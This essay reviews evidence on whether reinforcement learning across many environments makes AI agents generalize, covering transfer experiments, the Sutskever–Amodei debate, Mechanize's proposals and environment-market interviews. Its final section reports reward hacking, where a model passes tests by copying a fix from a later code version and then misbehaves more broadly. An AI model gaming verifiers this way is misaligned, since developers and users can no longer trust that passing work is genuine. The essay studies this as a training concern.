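The average suggests that gains from different environments overlap, but it is weak evidence about what would happen with a hundred environments. Individual results ranged from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 24, and training in the second environment may have undone some of what the agent learned in the first. Some gains added up. Training on ALFWorld alone raised the WebShop score by 5.7 points and training on SearchQA alone raised it by 18.5, a total of 24.2. Training on ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised it by 24.5, but the reverse order raised it by only 10.8.

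The steady gains from increasing the number of puzzle environments to 256 are also evidence against the flattest projection, though those puzzles did not require acting over many steps. The existing studies therefore do not show whether accumulation or overlap better describes what happens with agents. A direct test would train agents in 5, 20 and 100 environments with substantially different rules, using the same total computation each time, and test them in environments chosen in advance.

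### Sutskever and Amodei on generalization

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, described the pessimistic view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Patel suggested that models seemed smarter than their economic impact implied. Sutskever agreed that strong test scores were hard to reconcile with basic failures, such as a coding model that introduces a second bug when it fixes the first, then brings back the first when it fixes the second.

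Sutskever offered two explanations for why models do better on tests than in practical use. One, which he called more whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other was that developers take inspiration from public tests when they choose training environments. If models also generalize poorly, this training will improve their test scores much more than their usefulness. Sutskever considers poor generalization fundamental, saying that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

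Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practices for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first.

But the analogy doesn't show that long practice makes someone narrow. A student who does very well after 100 hours probably had more ability to begin with, and Sutskever says this student has the "it" factor. To measure the effect of practice, we would have to compare the same student, or the same model, with and without the practice. Experiments that do this with models find some losses on other tasks, but also many gains.

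In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the strongest reply to Sutskever's broader point. Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, asked him why companies build environments to teach models particular software if the models can learn as they work. Amodei answered that the environments are not meant to cover every skill. He expects models to begin to generalize as reinforcement learning moves from mathematics competitions to programming and then to many other tasks, as happened with early language models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of text and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalize.

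This is a good reason not to judge reinforcement learning in general by results from a few environments. But web text was already varied when developers collected it, while they have to choose or build each reinforcement learning environment. Sutskever pointed out that developers didn't have to think hard about which data to include in pretraining. If they model their environments on the same few tests, a larger collection may not be much broader. Amodei also said that Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no measurements in that part of the interview.

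### Mechanize and the case for thousands of environments

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (June 2025) wrote that current training in specialized environments produces abilities that "generalize poorly." They predicted that training across thousands of varied environments would instead produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks. Their company, Mechanize, whose investors include Dwarkesh Patel, sells environments to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in this prediction.

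They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years to attempt, working continuously at five minutes per problem. They also estimate that using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining a leading model would require tasks that would take people about 10,000 years.

To produce so many tasks, they propose replication training, in which a model recreates existing software from a detailed specification. A verifier can check whether the new program behaves exactly like the original. The tasks would reward careful reading, long periods of accurate work and recovery from mistakes, all of which are useful outside programming.

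The proposal's main weakness is that it varies the software much more than the kind of work. The model always receives a precise specification, and its goal is always to match a reference program. Thousands of these tasks could make it excellent at implementing specifications without teaching it to decide what to build. Barnett and colleagues partly acknowledge this, as they doubt that replication training would lead to full automation or to competence in high-level management.

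In a later essay, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) warn that the number of tasks can be a poor measure of their variety. They argue that making more tasks on a fixed budget lowers their average quality and narrows the range they cover.

Newer work suggests that automatically generated environments can still be useful. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, had one model both write environments as computer programs and learn to solve them. The model also wrote a hint for each environment, and its reward for designing the environment was

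design reward = average score with the hint − average score without it

An impossible environment scores 0 with or without the hint, and a trivial one scores 1 both times, so neither earns a design reward. An environment where the hint raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8 earns 0.5. This reward encourages the model to write problems that are just beyond its current ability but still solvable.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best method with fixed environments across eight tests in mathematics, science, programming and reasoning. The result weakens the claim that tasks that are easy to produce must be low quality. But greater variety alone may not explain the gain, because the environments also became harder as the model improved, and the model used a large collection of documents to create them.

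### What the environment market shows

Barber and Denain, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training environments. One founder told them that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. A researcher said that tasks should be similar enough to "leverage common skills."

These are informal opinions from unnamed people, many of whom sell environments, and the article does not give their data. The comment about mathematics conflicts with experiments in which mathematics training improved performance in programming and science, but it fits the studies that found little such transfer.

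Demand for environments is compatible with both arguments. According to Barber and Denain, developers increasingly want tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A developer might buy these to teach general office skills, or because each task is valuable in itself. One founder said the companies focus on what is valuable and easy to measure, which fits the second reason at least as well as the first.

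Buying skills one at a time could also be affordable. One interviewee said a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000, and several said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A copy with 100 tasks at $2,000 each would therefore cost $500,000. The news outlet The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy 2,000 such copies, not counting the cost of training. So the pessimistic argument could be right about transfer even if training in many environments produces a very useful system.

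### When narrow training should help more widely

The first condition for wider gains is that the model already has the component skills. Experiments with invented skills tested this directly, but extending it to office software or laboratory work is an inference.

Complete successes also have to appear often enough for training to begin. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Following this rule helps a model learn the training task, but doesn't ensure that what it learns will transfer to other tasks.

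Varied rules should also help. Zhang and colleagues argue for this in a position paper but don't test it. Experiments with growing collections of puzzles support it, as does the finding that adding irrelevant text to an agent's observations reduced its losses in other environments. Researchers have not established which features should vary most. A sensible design would keep a useful skill constant while changing the tools, feedback and wording around it, though this is still an inference. For example, an agent might practice finding and correcting errors in spreadsheets, databases and written reports.

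Good experimental evidence supports mixed training as a way to protect performance in the subjects it includes. For agents, Xi and colleagues found that training in all five environments together gave results similar to training in them one after another, although long training sequences caused some forgetting on ALFWorld and SearchQA. The comparison didn't test an environment left out of training, so the benefit of mixing in a new environment is still an inference.

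Stopping training early avoided much of the loss of coverage in mathematics, but there is less evidence that it helps transfer. Agents trained for longer lost more performance in other environments, but the researchers did not look for the best point to stop. Stopping too soon could also prevent a difficult skill from becoming reliable. Retiring individual tasks may work better than ending the whole run. One person Barber and Denain interviewed suggested replacing a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, though whether this improves transfer is untested.

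### Conduct can spread too

Training can also spread bad behavior. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model misbehaved more broadly after exploiting flawed verifiers during training. The people who spoke to Barber and Denain consistently named this exploitation, called reward hacking, as a top concern. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the solution in a later version of the code. The tests pass, so the algorithm reinforces the search for a ready-made answer along with the rest of the attempt. If many environments have the same weakness, looking for ways around the task becomes a habit that earns reward in all of them. More varied tasks would then help spread the habit, unless developers also fixed the verifiers.
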